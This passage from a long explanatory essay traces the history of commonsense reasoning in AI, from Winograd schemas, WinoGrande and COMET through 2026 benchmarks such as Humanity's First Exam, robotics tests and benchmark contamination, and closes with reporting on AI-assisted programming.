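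Pretrained language models then improved quickly. Vid Kocijan and colleagues trained one further on similar problems, and in May 2019 it reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences. By November another model had reached 90.1%, close to the human score of about 95%.

That last result came from Choi's group at the Allen Institute, which doubted its own success. In the same paper the group introduced WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 similar problems. *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*, in MIT Technology Review, describes how the group made it. Crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences using randomly chosen words, and three others checked each pair. An algorithm then removed problems with patterns that might give away the answer. People scored 94% on the remaining problems, and the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%. Choi called the earlier high scores "just a data-set-specific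 achievement" and said the field needed "a different game plan".

Davis objected that many of the new sentences were "seriously flawed" and did not use pronouns as English speakers do. Choi answered that people understood them anyway, so machines should too. Her reply is partly fair, but a model that misreads odd grammar has not necessarily failed at common sense. The drop in scores may reflect problems with both grammar and common sense.

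Kocijan and colleagues accepted that language models had beaten the original challenge, but denied that this showed common sense. They noted that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired. A model can choose the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. They also cited Elazar and colleagues, who found that models did significantly worse after they tightened the scoring and corrected for flaws in the data and for answers that had leaked into the training text. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for that choice.

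The warning from Kocijan and colleagues was an old one. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to Davis that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one type of problem without making progress on understanding, and Kocijan and colleagues admitted that he had been right. That history counts against the suspicion that they changed the standard once programs had met it, which a reader might have because Davis had helped to design the test and Marcus was a long-standing critic of deep learning. Their argument shows that a high score is poor evidence of common sense, since a program can pass the test for the wrong reasons, but it doesn't show that the models had none.

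### COMET

Choi instead planned to combine a language model with knowledge from people. Her group had built Atomic, a much larger successor to Event2Mind. She described it as a textbook for neural networks in Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers*. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on Atomic and called the result COMET.

In October 2019 Marcus was playing with GPT-2, OpenAI's latest language model. He asked it what you start when you stack kindling and logs in a fireplace and drop some matches. It answered "ick". Choi saw his post shortly before she was due to speak about her own system, COMET, and gave COMET a similar sentence about a man named Gary. Its first two suggestions were that Gary wanted "to start a fire" and "to make a fire", although some of its other eight made no sense.

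COMET addressed two problems that had held back Cyc. Atomic contained nothing about stacking kindling, but the language model could fill the gap with a guess based on the rest of its training text. It could also handle untidy English. When Quanta's reporter typed "Daddy goed to work", COMET returned the inference that Daddy wanted to make money. Human judges found 77.5% of its new inferences plausible, compared with 86% of the entries people had written.

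Marcus replied that COMET guessed well but not consistently, and that using statistics was not the same as understanding. Choi agreed that it relied on surface patterns, and thought the answer was to give it more informative ones. Their positions were closer than this exchange suggests, because COMET was a kind of hybrid, as Marcus had wanted, though it stored its knowledge as English phrases and had no rules for reasoning with them.

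In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) makes a general case for this approach, arguing that formal logic, which earlier researchers used, is the wrong medium for common sense. Logic guarantees that true premises lead to true conclusions, but everyday inferences are mostly good guesses that people drop when they learn more. Her example is a drawing of two monsters in a tunnel. Viewers see one chasing the other, and read anger in one face and fear in the other, although the faces are identical. If told that the monsters were rehearsing a dance, they would change their minds at once.

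She thought adding probabilities to the logic would not solve this, because somebody would still have to supply all the concepts and rules. People learn about the world through language, even though language is ambiguous, and she thought machines should do the same. Atomic had grown to 1.3 million entries by then, which she still considered far too few.

The most striking result in Choi's essay was a new version of Atomic, which her colleagues produced by extracting everyday knowledge from GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. Choi reports that it surpassed the version written by people in size, quality and diversity. In 2018 the institute had planned to collect common sense from crowdworkers on an unprecedented scale and teach it to machines. Four years later, a network trained mainly to predict text was generating that kind of knowledge itself. This was some of the evidence that Etzioni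 had said he had not seen. He had been unconvinced by GPT-3 itself, and told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that computing the probability of the next word does not amount to understanding.

Choi did not think that size alone would be enough either. Her group had also built Delphi, a system that judges everyday behaviour. For example, it rates helping a friend as acceptable, but helping a friend spread fake news as unacceptable. Her group trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments, and people agreed with 80% to 92% of its answers. They agreed with only 52.3% of answers from GPT-3 without that training. The comparison favours Delphi because it had been trained on the kind of question it was tested on, much as BERT had been for SWAG. Choi wrote that researchers were still "far from solving commonsense AI", and she listed making a system's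 answers consistent among the open problems. Marcus had criticised COMET for its inconsistent answers.

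## Common sense in AI systems from ChatGPT to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon anyone could test a language model's common sense. In an early example, from Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, ChatGPT correctly answered that ducks lay eggs, that lions do not, and that only some ticks carry Lyme disease. It did much better than GPT-3 on such questions.

By March 2023, AI models had nearly matched people on one of the Allen Institute's benchmarks and passed them on another. In OpenAI's report from that month, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, where people score 95.6%. It scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, against 94% for people, but a Google model fine-tuned on that kind of problem had already passed the human score in 2022.

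Any leading chatbot can now also answer the three questions Marcus asked in 2018, about Prince William, the polyester salad and the carrot. They have been in print since 2015, so newer questions make a better test. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable scored 81.9%. With only nine participants, a gap of about two points is weak evidence that either people or the model do better. The benchmark's team has since crossed out the claim on its website that people outperform every model.

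*BrainBench* (2026) had more uneven results. It tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 common-sense questions, asking each question several times. All eight models always got ten questions right, and none ever got three others right. Some categories contained questions of both kinds, so the models' success depended on how a question was designed to mislead as well as on its subject.

BrainBench's designers thought people would find the questions trivially easy, but did not check. This matters because people also make mistakes in everyday reasoning, and not only from inattention. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong the second time. Language models made some of the same errors as people, and different models tended to fail on the same questions.

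### How prediction picks up what nobody writes down

Davis and Marcus had complained that books and websites leave out the obvious, so at first it is unclear how a program could learn it from text. In Quanta Magazine's 2024 podcast *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, Choi explained that training raises the probability the network assigns to the correct next word. The usual measure of error for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability, so the error is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

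Hardly anyone writes that shirts on a washing line dry at the same time, but people do write about hanging out a large wash after breakfast and bringing it in at lunch. A network that predicted thirty shirts would take six times as long to dry as five would give "lunch" a low probability and do badly on many such passages. If training adjusts the weights so that the predicted drying time no longer depends on the number of shirts, its error decreases across all these passages at once. The network can therefore learn the rule even though no passage states it.

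Training rewards whatever predicts the text, and a question about drying times looks like a school arithmetic problem, where multiplying usually works. Choi told ChatGPT that five pieces of clothing had taken five hours to dry in the sun, and asked how long thirty would take. It answered 30 hours. After that question became well known, the model began to get it right, so Choi reworded it, and GPT-4 failed for another month or two. She then tried a shirt that takes three hours and a pair of trousers that takes five, and ChatGPT multiplied again, whereas a person who understands how clothes dry does not need separate training for each version.

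### When the test is in the training data

Choi's experience shows why a correct answer to a famous question proves little. The same problem, called contamination, affects whole benchmarks. If their questions and answers are online, a model may have been trained on them during pretraining and can score well by reproducing the answers.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for evidence that models had seen the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, during training. The researchers searched the web for the questions, reworded them, and tested whether models could reconstruct the originals. Rewording lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. The models showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of the questions.

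Models had apparently seen most of MMLU but lost only a modest part of their score when the wording changed, so they could have answered many of the questions without memorising them. MMLU mostly tests what people learn from study, so the 7-point drop can't simply be subtracted from a HellaSwag score. But HellaSwag and WinoGrande have been public since 2019, so their scores are very likely somewhat inflated too.

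### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google researchers published a test that deals with both contamination and rewording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers keep 432 of the questions private, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

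The team first collected 500 trial questions from social media, lists of known AI failures and elementary reasoning exams, and used them to identify 23 skills. It then wrote new questions, each testing one skill, and gave them to five models available in May and June 2026. It kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from an advanced model.

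The final exam has 136 families of four questions. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To pass a family, a model must answer each question correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers in a row.

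The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, with 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. When one correct answer in four tries was enough for each question, the top five solved every family, so they could answer all the questions but not consistently.

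A 2% failure rate means two wrong answers in 100 questions. If mistakes occur at random, the chance of answering all 100 correctly is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The 14% failure rate applies to families, not to individual questions. Out of 100 families, which require 1,600 answers in total, 14 would contain at least one mistake.

The two rates also show that the best models' errors are concentrated in a minority of families. If a model answered 97% of questions correctly and its errors were spread evenly, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶ of the families, or about 61%. The best models passed 86%. They are therefore more dependable on most kinds of question than the single-try score suggests, although users may not know which kinds to avoid.

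Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the best models were more accurate than a typical rater. The 86% figure required 16 correct answers, so it cannot be compared with the human average. The team also looked for questions that earlier models had missed, so models would probably make fewer errors on an ordinary set of easy questions.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. Images accompany 316 of the questions (58%), so models answered questions with images incorrectly at about twice the rate of questions without them. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

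Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the common sense and physical reasoning category, and eight more are about causes and hypothetical situations. Many of the others test vision, arithmetic or following instructions. The exam is therefore strong evidence that models are inconsistent on easy tasks, but much weaker evidence that they lack everyday knowledge.

### Physical common sense

Pictures can test everyday knowledge more directly. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark of things people infer from a scene without thinking. One photograph shows a long shelf of law journals, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. The existing gaps have room for them, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash got this wrong in every one of three attempts. All three models also mistook the people around a parked aircraft for visitors,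 although its open access panels show that they are crew preparing it. Elorian picked these examples because the models failed on them, so they show a weakness but not how common it is.

Some failures of this kind may come from poor visual perception. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, while three people averaged 96.1%. A model that can't follow a line through a tangle may also miss the gaps on a shelf, even if it knows a lot about books. Newer models have come out since, so the score is a poor guide to what the best models can do in December.

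Robots are a harder test because they have to act on what they know. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, covers four leading models' results on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks. The models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at handling objects. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot easily with both hands.

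The article concludes that the models lack physical common sense. That is partly right, but a language model can state that pots have handles for lifting. The model did not use that knowledge when choosing a grip. Davis and Marcus's robot waiter would have the same problem if it could explain why nobody wants a cockroach in their wine but still poured wine into a glass with one in it.

Performance also depends on how a model is connected to the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they controlled the robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. Much of the physical skill in such a system therefore comes from the controller.

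Controllers are improving quickly as well. The designer of a set of household challenges for humanoid robots admitted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple hardware could do. He had expected spreading peanut butter and putting a key in a lock to require a sense of touch, but the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. A person operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a network learns from the recordings, so nobody has to program how peanut butter behaves. However, a robot that needs hundreds of demonstrations of a task has not shown much transfer between tasks.

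### Transfer to new rooms

The Breakout agent that Marcus cited failed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a similar test with much larger changes. Language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

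Artificial Analysis reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes. No one had trained it on those rooms, so it had to apply its notes from practice to a new setting. An agent as brittle as the Breakout one would have failed almost everywhere. The failures are harder to interpret, since a robot can drop a box because the room is unfamiliar or because it is clumsy in any room. The test also covers new versions of a practised task, which are easier than an entirely new task.

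Games provide less evidence about transfer here. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write out a game's rules with access to its source code, so the model did not have to work out an unfamiliar game by playing it.

Robots have improved very quickly on benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now take the top two places in the company's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with very good results after five attempts. Still,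 the best system is less than 80% reliable on more than half of Playground's tasks.

### What Marcus, Choi and LeCun now think

Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Marcus listed reasons why Amazon had not put a large language model into Alexa, and Language Log reprinted the list. He called such models "inherently unreliable" and wrote that they produced words, not actions, and that nobody knew how to turn words into actions dependably. The objection about actions is much weaker now, since language models operate computers and lead a robot ranking. Humanity's First Exam supports the objection about reliability, at least for uses where one mistake has serious consequences.

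In 2025 Marcus pointed out that leading models had begun to write and run code while working on a problem, and he counted this as a success for the hybrid systems he had long recommended. He has a good case, because running code is symbolic reasoning and the robots in Artificial Analysis's test rely on it. The best reply is that the neural network itself writes the code and determines when a program would help, without anyone having to supply a million rules about the world, as Lenat did for Cyc.

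Choi said in the 2024 podcast that language models could do more than scientists had expected. She thought their abilities mainly reflected the intelligence that people had put on the internet, and that the models learned very differently from children. Babies form guesses about objects and experiment with them, while a model reads whatever text it is given, in whatever order. Still, a strange way of learning can produce real knowledge. Her test was whether a model could handle a reworded question, and by late 2026 the best models passed a stricter version of it in 86% of families.

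LeCun remains the most sceptical about text. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models, which learn to predict what will happen in a physical environment. He has argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes:

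16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The calculation assumes that a byte of vision is as useful as a byte of text, which is doubtful because most of what we see hardly changes from one second to the next. Leading models now also train on images, and they are doing well with robots. But Anthropic found that they mostly fail without a separate controller, which suggests that LeCun is right about at least part of what it takes to control a body.

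### Thompson's later reporting

Thompson returned to language models within a week of ChatGPT's release. Language Log lists his essay "On Bullshit, and AI-Generated Prose", which Medium published on 6 December 2022. The title echoes *On Bullshit* by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech made without concern for whether it is true.

In March 2026 the New York Times Magazine published Clive Thompson's article "Coding After Coders: The End of Computer Programming as We Know It", for which he interviewed more than 70 software developers. According to Slashdot's *Will AI Bring 'the End of Computer Programming As We Know It'?*, AI wrote nearly all the code at the start-ups he covered and not quite half at Google, where engineers worked about 10% faster overall. Many developers were happy to stop writing code by hand, but some felt their skills weakening, and critics expected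 companies to end up with a lot of bloated code.

Dash, one of the people Thompson interviewed, explained the enthusiasm in *What do coders do after AI?* (2026). He told Thompson that language models take the drudgery out of programming and leave people the creative part, but in the arts they take the creative part and leave people the drudgery.

Thompson also explained why programmers can use systems that still make things up. They can make an AI agent run and test its code, so they catch many mistakes before anyone relies on the result. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, reproduces the passage, in which he tells Thompson that lawyers lack this advantage. A lawyer can't run a brief to find out whether the AI invented something in it. Even in programming, a test only checks what somebody thought to check. An agent that misunderstands what a customer wants can write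 code that passes every test, and noticing the mistake still takes common sense.
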